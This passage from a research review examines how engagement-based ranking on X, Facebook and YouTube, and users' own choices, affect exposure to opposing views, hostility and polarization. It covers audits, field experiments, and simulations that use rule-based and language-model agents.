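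That result depends on a very small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement ranking had chosen. People might welcome polite posts from their opponents if the pool contained any. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, the feed contained far less hostility and no longer had more like-minded content. With only three possible scores, many tweets must have tied, so the tie-breaking rule had a lot of influence.

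### More of the other side, and angrier

Engagement ranking can show people more posts from the other side while making those posts more hostile. A measure of variety would count this as an improvement. Suppose nine of the ten political posts in someone's feed come from their own side and one comes from the other, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the ranking replaces three of the posts from their own side with insults from opponents, entropy rises to 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1. The feed is then more varied and probably less pleasant, but not a filter bubble.

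Newer data from X suggest how this can happen. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. Participants reported how important 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, were to them. A language model identified which values the posts expressed, and the team compared each user's ranking of the values with those in their feed.

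The posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values in the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts correlated at −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues think replies explain much of this. The posts that people liked and reposted generally matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People sometimes reply to object, so a system that gives replies a large weight will show them more posts to object to. In 2023, Twitter's formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

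The evidence for that explanation is thin, though. The analysis covered 961 reactions from 149 people, and only about 65 of those reactions (6.8%) were replies. The study is also observational, and the team says future work must test the mechanism causally.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely confirmed the mechanism. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait", posts meant to provoke anger. X had therefore given replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published code shows a smaller boost, adding 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, and so quadrupling it, for original posts by people who follow each other. Bier gave no measurements for the reduction in ragebait,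 but a reduction would fit the formula, because raising the scores of friends' posts pushes strangers' ragebait down the feed even if its own scores stay the same.

### Asking people what they want

If reactions are a poor guide to what people value, companies could give more weight to what people say they value. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms (2025)* let X users choose which values their feeds should favour, and found that the resulting ranking was uncorrelated with the engagement-based one. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation (2026)* found that young adults clearly distinguished posts that attract engagement from those an ideal feed should prioritise. They also judged feeds as a whole, for example by the balance of perspectives. Surveys that ask about one post at a time, as most do, can't capture a wish for balance.

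Companies already use surveys to some extent. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking (2024)* reports on a workshop of 18 experts, including people from seven large platforms. As Milli and colleagues summarise it, the group agreed that many platforms predict survey answers and use the predictions in their rankings, and that this can help keep users. The main difficulty is that few people answer surveys, while every session produces clicks and viewing times, so survey answers are harder to predict.

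The best ranking target for a company's business depends on how far ahead the company looks. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to take the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But they were more willing to pay for the service that used their ideal preferences, and more inclined to use it again. A company that judged the two services by clicks would probably choose the one people were less inclined to reuse.

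Epstein told 404 Media that feeds based on users' values could produce "value echo chambers", which he called scary. He also speculated that many people care about seeing diverse content, which is not one of the 19 values his team measured. Whether such feeds create echo chambers may therefore depend on what users are asked. Someone who rejects every post from the other party might still want a feed that includes that party's best arguments.

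### Moving hostile posts up and down

Testing whether hostile posts change people's feelings requires varying how many of those posts people see. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this on X without the company's help. *Affective polarization* is the gap between warmth towards one's own political side and warmth towards the other. The team measured warmth towards the other side by asking Democrats and Republicans how warmly they felt about the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100.

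Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feed before they saw it. A language model checked political posts for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The team counted a post as polarizing if it contained at least four of the eight. Before the intervention, such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

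The study ran for ten days per person in the summer of 2024, during the US election campaign, and the extension changed nothing for the first three. After that, it treated people in two parallel experiments, each with its own control group:

- In the first, with 727 people, it moved polarizing posts far down the feed, an average of 85 per person per day. Exposure to them fell by 91% compared with the control group.
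- In the second, with 529 people, it inserted about 11 polarizing posts a day from other participants' feeds. Exposure rose by 23%.

The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer polarizing posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. People surveyed inside the feed also reported less anger and sadness when they saw fewer of these posts and more when they saw additional ones, but these effects had faded by the end.

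The two experiments had opposite results, as expected if the posts were the cause, and 74% of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience. But both results for warmth were barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first. All participants were partisans whose feeds were at least 5% political, and nobody measured whether the change lasted beyond a day.

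The experiments varied how hostile the posts were, without adding or removing a political side as such, and this alone changed how people felt. Someone could therefore become more polarized in a feed with plenty of opposing views, or less polarized in one with few.

The two experiments also bear on whether companies need hostility to keep people engaged. Neither detected a change in time spent, likes or reposts, although both could have missed smaller effects. Political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, but polarizing posts got no more than other political posts. This seems at odds with *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, an earlier study of Facebook and Twitter that linked posts about political opponents to higher engagement. That study was correlational and covered posts by news outlets and members of the US Congress, rather than everything individual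 people saw in their feeds.

A newer field test compared an engagement ranking, a chronological feed and a ranking designed to limit the influence of extreme users. The last of these ranked very frequent posters lower, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Over two months and roughly 20 million posts, it cut exposure to toxic content without reducing users' enjoyment of the platform, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). Because the ranking changed several things at once, it is hard to tell which change helped.

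### When changing the user pays

The rankings above predict what someone will do right after seeing a post. Engineers can also train a system on a longer-term reward, such as total clicks over several months. One method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to higher total reward. Such a system can increase its total reward by changing what people want.

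Suppose a user has a 50% chance of clicking on a balanced news story and a 40% chance of clicking on an outraged one. Each outraged story the user sees raises their chance of clicking on the next one by five percentage points, up to a maximum of 90%.

| Stories shown | Expected clicks, balanced only | Expected clicks, outraged only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.15 |
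| 20 | 10 | 15.25 |

A system trained only on the next click would always show this user the balanced story, but one trained on total clicks over 20 stories would learn to show the outraged ones, because they make the user click more easily later, which more than makes up for the clicks lost early on. The system only needs enough data to find that one sequence of stories gets more clicks than another, so this can happen without anyone intending it and without the system having any concept of persuasion.

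In the models by Jiang and colleagues discussed earlier, tastes drifted as a side effect of showing people what they already liked, whereas here the drift itself increases the reward.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Evans and Kasirzadeh simulated a system that recommended political content. It consistently learned to polarize users with its early recommendations so that later ones would succeed more reliably, which they called "user tampering". The simulated users could be polarized in this way, so the experiment shows that a learning system will exploit that susceptibility if it exists, but not whether real users have it.

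In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then penalised the recommender for moving preferences outside a range considered safe, for example one based on how preferences would have changed without the system's interference. In simulations, the penalised systems avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement. The safe range is hard to choose because some changes that only happen through a recommender, such as discovering jazz, are harmless.

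Neither paper tested its idea on real people, and the experiments by Piccardi and colleagues give only mixed support. They suggest that a feed can change political feelings within a week, which the argument requires. But the argument also requires that the changed users engage more, and Piccardi and colleagues detected no such increase. A week may be too short, since the increase would take time to appear.

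The incentive also seems weaker in a system like X's, whose published formula adds up immediate reactions. But engineers could still introduce it when they choose between versions of the ranking. Milli and colleagues note that companies compare rankings in experiments and favour those that keep users coming back. If one set of weights happened to make people more dependent on outrage and therefore more loyal, the company could end up choosing it, even though the system predicts only immediate reactions. A two-week experiment would be less likely to favour those weights than a year-long one.

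### What people learn to post

Ranking may also change what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that engagement ranking rewards some messages, so people who post learn what spreads, and the information available to everyone gradually changes. On this view, ranking could do serious damage even if reading a ranked feed for a few months barely changes anyone's beliefs.

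Some evidence supports the first step, that people who post pay attention to the ranking. Within days of X's August release, the marketing agency Foreground Digital was advising readers to "make posts people forward" and to avoid getting muted. The trade publication Social Media Today covered a Business Insider analysis of what users should and should not post. But such advice doesn't show that people changed how they post, and it doesn't call for hostility. It recommends posts that make sense without a click to another page, which might mean clearer writing and fewer links to news sites.

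Clementson's article is a commentary, and its argument is plausible but unproven. A direct test would randomly give some people's angry posts more reach and check whether those people then wrote more of them. Researchers could also compare posts before and after a change in the weights, using a similar platform as a control.

Experiments that change only what readers see, including those on Facebook, Instagram and X, are poorly suited to detecting whether ranking changes what people post, because the treated and untreated groups get posts from the same pool of people. The Twitter audit has a similar problem. If years of engagement ranking had led people to write angrier tweets, the chronological feed would contain those tweets too, so comparing it with the ranked feed would understate the ranking's influence.

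## How much narrowing comes from users' own choices

Someone who reads only one side's political news on Facebook may do so because their friends share nothing else, because the ranking hides the other side, or because they habitually skip it. Friends and other sources post some stories, the ranking puts some of those on the screen, and the user opens a few. Opposing content can drop out at any of these steps, and clicks alone are not enough to tell where it did.

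*Selective exposure* is people's tendency to choose content that matches their views. It can affect both whom they follow and what they open. To measure its effect, researchers need to know what people could have chosen at each step, and for years only the platforms had records of this.

### The first measurement on Facebook

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) used such records. All three researchers worked for Facebook, which funded the study.

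The study covered six months in 2014 and early 2015 and included 10.1 million American users who stated a political leaning in their profiles. A text classifier separated hard news, such as politics and world affairs, from sports, entertainment and travel. The team scored each story by the average leaning of the people who shared it. This score doesn't measure the story's own slant, so a neutral report that only conservatives share counts as conservative.

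In about 3.8 billion cases, a user's friend had shared a hard news story. The stories appeared on users' screens 903 million times, and users clicked on them 59 million times. Ranking and limited scrolling therefore removed about three quarters of what friends shared, and users did not click on the stories in more than nine tenths of the remaining cases. These losses make someone's news more one-sided only if they remove more of one side than the other. *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015), a summary on the company's website, gives the share of opposing stories at each step.

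| Hard news | Opposing stories, liberals | Opposing stories, conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 23% | 34% |
| Shown in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked | 20% | 29% |

The biggest loss came before any ranking, especially for liberals, because people's friends tend to share their politics.

To measure the effect of ranking, the team compared how likely the feed was to show stories shared by friends that agreed with the user's views and stories that opposed them. Opposing stories were 8% less likely to appear for liberals and 5% less likely for conservatives. Once a story was on the screen, liberals were 6% less likely to click on it if it was opposing, and conservatives 17% less likely. The click figures are adjusted for a story's position in the feed, because the ranking decides the order and people click less on lower links.

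Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limit exposure to opposing content more than algorithms do. This was true of the conservatives in their data, but for liberals the algorithm's ranking had a slightly larger effect than users' choices about what to click.

Opposing news rarely disappeared altogether. Among people whose friends had shared at least one agreeing and one opposing story, 96% saw an opposing story in their feed and 54% clicked on one. For agreeing stories, the figures were 99% and 87%.

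The sample leaves out most Facebook users because it includes only those who stated a political leaning. *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), a follow-up post by the same team, reports that 25% of active American adult users did so, and that men and frequent users were more likely to. In a preliminary analysis, users with weaker stated leanings had more opposing content at every step, so the study may overstate how one-sided the news is for people who care less about politics.

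The framing drew more criticism. Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, recalls that critics objected to the comparison between choices and algorithms partly because it ignored Facebook's friend suggestions, which help determine whose posts are available. The comparison also left out how much an interface steers what people do. The measured effect of ranking also partly reflects users' behavior, since what appears on the screen depends on how often they visit and how far they scroll.

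### Where segregation grew in 2020

*Asymmetric Ideological Segregation In Exposure To Political News on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to 208 million American users during the 2020 election. It compared the political news that people could have seen in their feeds with the news that appeared there and the news they engaged with. Its measure of segregation is 0 when liberals and conservatives get the same news and 1 when they have none in common.

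"Asymmetric Ideological Segregation in Exposure to Political News on Facebook" reports that segregation was high, increased after the algorithm ranked the news, and increased again in the news users engaged with. It also reports that a large group of sources had an exclusively conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent. Most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had identified as misinformation came from this group.

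How much segregation increases after ranking depends on whether it is counted by website or by story. Suppose 100 liberals read one story on Yahoo and 100 conservatives read another. Segregation is 0 by website, because everyone visited Yahoo, but 1 by story. Messing's letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), points out that segregation increased after ranking when the team counted by website, but not to any meaningful extent when it counted by story.

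Messing suggests that the ranking may have demoted links to sites with mixed content, such as YouTube and Reddit. That would raise segregation by website even if the individual stories people saw were no more one-sided than before.

In a reply printed with the letter, González-Bailón and Lazer argue that the overall figure, which is close to zero, hides opposite effects. When segregation was measured by story, ranking increased it for posts from users and pages but greatly reduced it for posts from groups. Ranking also increased segregation among people with a strong interest in politics. So it seems to have separated people's news in some parts of Facebook and mixed it in others.

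Measuring segregation by story instead of by website also weakens the case that users' own choices cause it. According to a caption in the original paper, which Messing quotes, the difference between the news available to people and the news they engaged with appears only when measured by website. Most of the segregation by story must therefore have already been present in what friends, pages and groups posted.

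According to Messing, Facebook's ranking also seems to have shown both liberals and conservatives more liberal content, perhaps because conservative posts were more likely to break the platform's rules. Such a shift would make liberals' feeds more one-sided and conservatives' feeds less so. Few people would call this a filter bubble if it came from demoting misinformation.

### How audits separate the system from the user

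Outside researchers usually can't see what a platform could have shown someone. Many study viewing histories instead, but Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* explains why these are ambiguous. If someone watches more and more right-wing videos, the platform may have recommended more of them, or the person may have kept choosing them from a mixed set of recommendations.

An *audit* avoids this ambiguity by controlling the clicks and recording what the system recommends. There are three main designs:

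- Simulated accounts watch videos picked by the researchers and then follow a fixed rule, such as always taking the top recommendation. Researchers can run thousands of them, but the accounts have no real person's history.
- Real users log in to their own accounts and follow a fixed rule for one session. The system then responds to a real history, although the new clicks are artificial.
- A *counterfactual bot* copies a real person's history and then obeys only the recommender. A second bot continues to copy the person, so researchers can compare the two paths.

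A systematic review of research on YouTube recommendations and problematic content found that most studies ignored personalisation. Researchers typically started from chosen videos and followed the recommendations from there. This method can show where YouTube's recommendations lead, but not whether two people with different histories would see different ones.

### YouTube users told what to click

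For *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (2026), Brown, Bisbee and colleagues recruited 1,639 American YouTube users in autumn 2020. Each user installed a browser plug-in that recorded recommendations, then started from one of 24 randomly assigned videos. Some clicked whichever recommendation interested them most, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second one. The team estimated each video's political leaning from its metadata.

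Republicans received somewhat more conservative recommendations than other participants when people chose for themselves, but not when they followed the fixed rules. Brown and colleagues conclude that users' behaviour was the main cause of the mild echo chambers they found.

Their other results suggest that the algorithm was still involved. In both groups, the leaning of the current video strongly predicted the leaning of the next recommendations. Among earlier videos, the two most recently watched mattered most. A Republican who chose a conservative video would therefore tend to get more conservative recommendations, whereas a system that ignored the current video would not have responded to that choice.

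The algorithm also narrowed the range of political leanings in its recommendations as participants went on, and it moved towards moderately conservative content whichever party they supported. Brown and colleagues did not find that the recommendations generally led to extreme content. But their results come from a single session with a convenience sample and describe YouTube in 2020.

In an earlier version of the study, *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2022) reported instead that the algorithm itself pushed people into mild echo chambers. According to Brookings, the 527 participants in that version all followed fixed rules for 20 steps. By the end, the difference between the recommendations liberals and conservatives received was statistically significant but very small.

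The change may be partly due to who was compared. The 2022 version compared liberals with conservatives, while the 2026 version compared Republicans with everyone else. A group that includes independents as well as Democrats will differ less from Republicans, which makes a small effect harder to detect. Both versions are compatible with an algorithm that has a slight effect on its own and a larger one when it responds to users' partisan choices.

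Averages can also hide unusual cases. In the 2022 version, 14 of the 527 participants (about 3%) ended up in what the team called rabbit holes, meaning their recommendations were both narrow and more extreme than 95% of all those recorded. On a platform as large as YouTube, even a much smaller percentage would be many people.

### Bots that stop copying a person

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, compared YouTube's recommendations with what real people went on to watch. They selected 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing was recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these histories, 32 were centrist and 93 came from a far-right group. The team deliberately oversampled the far-right group, which made up only 1.12% of the histories in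 the wider sample.

For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed the recommender in different ways:

- The first always took the top video in the sidebar.
- The second took a random video from the top 30 in the sidebar.
- The third took a random video from the top 15 on the homepage.

The team defined a user's preference as

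preference = partisanship of the person's path − partisanship of the recommender's path

A positive number means the person watched more right-wing videos than the recommender alone would have supplied. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the person's history. Far-left viewers showed a similar pattern in a further experiment. On average, relying only on recommendations led to less partisan viewing.

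In the published regression, the estimated gap for the bot that took the top sidebar video is 0.029 plus about 0.003 for each far-right video among the first 60, so 30 such videos would bring it to roughly 0.12. The 0.029 applies to a hypothetical viewer with no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos in the first 60, so it isn't the average effect, although Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite its positive value as confirmation that recommendations moderate people's viewing. The direct comparisons between bots are better evidence for that claim.

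The team also tested whether the recommender overreacts when someone watches several far-right videos in quick succession, and it didn't seem to. After such bursts, the real people generally went on to watch more partisan videos than the bots that followed recommendations.

Another experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a user's viewing changes. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right user's history, then switched to a centrist's. In the preprint *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) report that the sidebar's recommendations looked like a centrist's after about 30 more videos, however long the far-right history had been. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still included some far-right videos after the bots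 had watched 90 of the centrist's videos.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that YouTube routinely drives partisans to greater extremes, at least after it changed its algorithm in 2019. They are weaker evidence that YouTube has no narrowing effect. People who watch a lot of far-right content are so unusual that almost any other source of videos, including a list of popular ones, would be more moderate than their own choices. The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and the watch histories covered only desktop computers.

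### Simulated partisans

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, seem to contradict this. They trained 100,000 simulated accounts, each on 100 videos from one of five political categories between "very left" and "very right". They estimated a video's slant from the Twitter users who had posted it:

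slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

where R and L are the numbers of prominent right-wing and left-wing accounts that those users followed. A video whose sharers followed 80 right-wing and 20 left-wing accounts would score 0.6, the threshold for "very right".

The homepage mostly recommended videos that matched the political leaning an account was trained on. For very-left accounts, 77% of first recommendations were left or very left, and for very-right accounts, 81.7% were right or very right. Across the first eight recommendations, these shares fell to 57.2% and 68.7%. Even so, 23% of the first eight recommendations for very-left accounts came from the right or very right.

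The accounts then followed the "up next" recommendations for 20 videos. Very-right accounts saw more very-right videos as they went, but very-left accounts did not see more very-left ones. The average slant of videos that matched an account's politics became only slightly more extreme, moving from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left.

Recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had classed as problematic, such as conspiracy channels, rose from 1.2% of the total at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. Over the whole trail, 36.1% of accounts encountered at least one such recommendation. Each account received about 80 recommendations, so even a small percentage gives many accounts at least one encounter.

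Haroon et al. and Hosseinmardi et al. differ mainly in the baselines they use. Suppose a partisan watches videos with an average slant of 0.8, and the system recommends videos averaging 0.4 to the partisan and 0 to a neutral viewer. The partisan's recommendations are then 0.4 further towards their own side than the neutral viewer's, but also 0.4 more moderate than the videos the partisan chooses to watch.

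In Haroon and colleagues' study, the homepage recommendations leaned towards the account's side but were less one-sided than the training videos it had watched. When the slant of those videos rose by 1, the slant of the first recommendation rose by 0.58, and that of the first eight by 0.36.

The accounts were also less realistic than the counterfactual bots. They watched only political videos from one category, for 30 seconds each, without logging in. Few people watch YouTube like that, and the system would presumably recommend fewer political videos to someone who also watches football and cooking. Because the accounts always accepted the recommendation, the audit measured what YouTube offers partisans without measuring which of those videos they would choose to watch. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on real users' clicks.

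The audits disagree about which way YouTube leans overall. Haroon and colleagues found a bias to the right, and Brown and colleagues found a drift towards moderately conservative content. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 logged-in bots, reports the opposite. Each team scored videos differently, and so placed the political centre differently. A lean that affects every user equally isn't a personalised bubble, although it could still narrow the political information people see.

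### Search results and everyday browsing

Search engines allow a direct comparison between what people see and what they choose. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news…*, a study of Google Search, recorded both for volunteers around the American elections of 2018 and 2020. In both years, the news sites that people clicked on in Google's results, and those they visited in all their browsing, matched their politics more closely than the results as a whole did. Their clicks and browsing also included more unreliable news than the results.

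This is hard to reconcile with Pariser's account of a search engine that hides opposing views. But people write their own search queries, so the results also reflect their choices. And everyday browsing includes pages people reached through other recommenders, such as Facebook's, so free choice can't explain the whole difference between browsing and search results.

Selective exposure also depends on the topic. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* combined browsing histories from Europe and the United States with surveys of the same people. Participants visited far less political news than non-political news, but they sorted themselves by ideology much more strongly when reading about politics, especially on longer visits. Measures that include every visit to a news site therefore tend to understate selective exposure to political news.

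On Twitter, ranking added to the effect of people's own choices for at least some users. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* used data from real users to test whether the ranking amplified some of the accounts they followed more than others. For 51 far-left participants, it increased the reach of the far-left accounts they followed by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 42.6%). It reduced the reach of right-leaning accounts by an estimated 11.2%, but that confidence interval included zero.

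### Choices the system has already influenced

All these studies count a user's current behavior as the user's own choice, but years of recommendations may have influenced it. For example, someone might have joined a political group in 2016 because Facebook suggested it, made friends there, and by 2020 clicked on most of what those friends posted. A study of this person's feed that year would count the group's posts as available news and the clicks as individual choice, without measuring the effect of Facebook's original suggestion.

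Messing makes this point about Facebook's systems for suggesting friends, pages and groups, and notes that González-Bailón and colleagues say something similar in their supplement. Most opposing news dropped out in 2015 at the choice of friends, and nobody has separated the user's part in that choice from the system's.

The YouTube experiments have the same difficulty. Brookings puts the share of YouTube views that come from recommendations at around 70%. If that is roughly right, many of the videos in the histories the bots copied were recommendations that users had accepted. The "preference" in the bot experiment is then the difference between a person choosing with the recommender's help and the recommender choosing alone. The bots don't show what the person would have watched without recommendations.

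In an earlier study, described in the University of Pennsylvania's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi's team found that people's taste for radical content on YouTube correlated strongly with their taste for it elsewhere online. This suggests that many of them didn't depend on YouTube's recommender to find it. But the correlation could also arise if people acquired the taste on YouTube and then took it to other sites.

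Users' choices also influence the ranking. In 2015, Facebook's ranking depended partly on how often people had clicked on links to particular websites and interacted with particular friends. Some of the 5% to 8% reduction that Bakshy and colleagues attributed to ranking therefore resulted from users' own earlier clicks.

The forgetting experiment does not settle the matter either, because it does not show that past recommendations soon stop affecting what people choose. YouTube's sidebar adjusted within about 30 videos because the bots switched abruptly to a centrist's viewing. A person whose interests had changed through years of recommendations might never make that switch.

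To measure the system's full influence on choice, researchers would have to assign new users to different recommenders when they join, include friend and group suggestions, and follow the users for years. Brown and colleagues observed a single session, and the bots followed recommendations for 60 videos. Experiments that change established users' feeds for several months can detect some later effects, such as changes in whom people follow, but they also start with people whose habits the platform has had years to influence.

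## Following, sharing and unfollowing without a ranking algorithm

Years of recommendations may have shaped a real user's choices, but simulated users can start with no history, on a platform that doesn't rank posts. If they still separate into like-minded groups, echo chambers don't require a learned ranking. Sasahara, Chen and colleagues (2019) simulated such a platform in *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers*. The simulated users move towards views close to their own, repost what they agree with and unfollow accounts they disagree with.

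### How the groups form

Every user has an opinion between −1 and 1 and follows a fixed number of accounts. Opinions and follow links are random at the start. A user's screen shows the ten most recent posts from followed accounts, including anything those accounts have reposted. At each step, the simulation picks one user at random, who does three things:

1. The user's opinion shifts towards the posts that lie within a distance ε, the user's tolerance. Posts further away have no effect.
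2. With probability p, the user reposts one of the tolerable posts. Otherwise the user posts their own opinion.
3. With probability q, the user picks an intolerable post at random, unfollows the account that posted or reposted it, and follows another account instead.

The rule for the change of opinion is

new opinion = old opinion + μ × (average of tolerable posts − old opinion)

where μ is the strength of social influence. At μ = 0.5, the user moves halfway to the average.

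Suppose a user with an opinion of 0.10 follows four accounts that always post opinions of −0.7, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, respectively. Tolerance is 0.4 and influence is 0.5.

| Turn | Tolerable posts | Their average | User's opinion | Change of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.13 | Drops −0.7 and happens to follow 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.19 | None |
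| 3 | −0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.22 | None |
| 4 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.31 | Drops −0.2 |

The account at −0.2 never changed its view. The user could tolerate it at first, but the new account moved the user's view too far from −0.2, and the user then unfollowed the account there too. Unfollowing changes which accounts influence people, which in turn affects whom they unfollow next.

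Random replacements lead to separation because the user keeps the ones that agree and replaces the others again. Each new account is as likely to disagree with the user as any other, but if half of all accounts are tolerable, it takes two tries on average to fill a place with one that stays.

Sasahara and colleagues ran the model with 100 users and 400 follow links, then removed its parts in turn. Without unfollowing, the network kept its original links, though opinions could still form separate clusters after a long time. Without social influence, nobody changed their mind, but like-minded users still grouped together, and the network could split after a very long time. When both were present and reasonably strong, separate groups formed much faster.

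Sasahara and colleagues suggest that echo chambers may be inevitable given these habits. But in their results, the number of groups depends on tolerance. A tolerance of 0.4 gives about two groups, and a high enough tolerance gives a single group that agrees on everything. The model also can't produce an opinion more extreme than the most extreme one at the start, because people only ever move towards an average of posts they have seen.

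The team compared the model with retweets among 18,470 Twitter users before the 2010 American midterm elections. These users formed a conservative and a progressive cluster. Twitter showed posts in time order until 2016, so a learned ranking can't explain that division. The comparison is a limited test of the model, because the team adjusted influence and tolerance to fit the data and stopped the simulation once it was as segregated as the real network. The model also came close to the real share of closed triangles, in which a post can reach someone both directly and through a third person, and this is better evidence for it. But if the simulation had continued, it would have cut every link between people who disagreed, and the real network still had such links. People probably follow some accounts for reasons the model leaves out, such as friendship or a shared hobby.

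### Language models as users

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, used a language model to simulate users because numbers can't capture why someone follows an account after reading its posts. They took 500 profiles from an American election survey, with details such as age, religion and party, and had the model expand them into biographies. Over 10,000 steps, randomly selected users read news headlines and wrote posts, reposted others' posts or followed new accounts, but could not unfollow anyone.

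The users mostly followed people from their own party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index, which subtracts same-party links from cross-party links and divides by the total. The index averaged −0.84 over five runs, so about 92% of links stayed within a party. Followers were also distributed very unequally, with the top 10% of users holding 75–80% of them. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, and in one run it was almost zero.

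In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, five of the ten posts in each timeline came from strangers, and the simulation favoured strangers' posts that already had many reposts. This is a simple popularity ranking, although it doesn't learn about individual users, so their claim that these patterns arose without recommendation algorithms isn't quite right. One of their six interventions is a fairer test because it showed the strangers' posts in time order instead.

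| Intervention | Followers of the most-followed user | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Show strangers' posts in time order | 56 | Following as partisan as before; partisan users gained more of an advantage |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | No measurable effect on partisanship |
| Show more posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Favour posts that score well on empathy and reasoning | 168 | Slightly less partisan following; partisan users lost much of their advantage |
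| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | More following and reposting |
| Hide biographies when users decide whom to follow | 192 | Little change |

The chronological feed made attention much more equal because posts no longer gained extra exposure by being popular. It didn't reduce partisan following, so the popularity ranking didn't cause the separation between parties in this simulation. Showing people more posts from the other party didn't help either, because they still engaged mainly with their own side.

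Favouring empathy and reasoning brought the average E–I index to −0.74, the largest improvement in the test, but about 87% of the links were still within a party.

### How far to trust simulated users

Results like these can depend on details unrelated to social media. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 users with fixed opinions on a fixed network, and described each user either in bullet points or in prose. They measured how strongly users preferred to interact with others who shared their opinion, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means complete separation. Switching from bullet points to prose lowered the score by 0.194 with GPT-5.2 and by 0.035 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no significant change for two other models.

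GPT-5.2's users chose the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, under both descriptions 99.7% of the time, but they chose the same target only 55.1% of the time. A researcher who compared only the types of action would have missed the difference in targets.

Even the findings about which settings matter are inconsistent. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, reported that showing users simulated by GPT-5.2 ten posts instead of five increased separation, while changing how often users were active made no significant difference. The later paper reports the opposite for both settings with the same language model.

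Results can reasonably depend on the starting network, since a real network's starting links should matter too. In the earlier paper, the share of interactions within the same side rose from 46% to 54% when the starting network contained slightly more links between like-minded users. The problem is that results also depend on choices with no real-world counterpart, such as the use of bullet points.

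Ye and colleagues did not rerun Larooij and Törnberg's simulation. Larooij and Törnberg found the same general patterns with three different language models, so strongly partisan following is probably a stable result of their setup, but small differences between the interventions may not be. Even a stable result would be unrealistic if language models simulate partisans as more single-minded than real ones, because every version of the simulation would then separate them too much.

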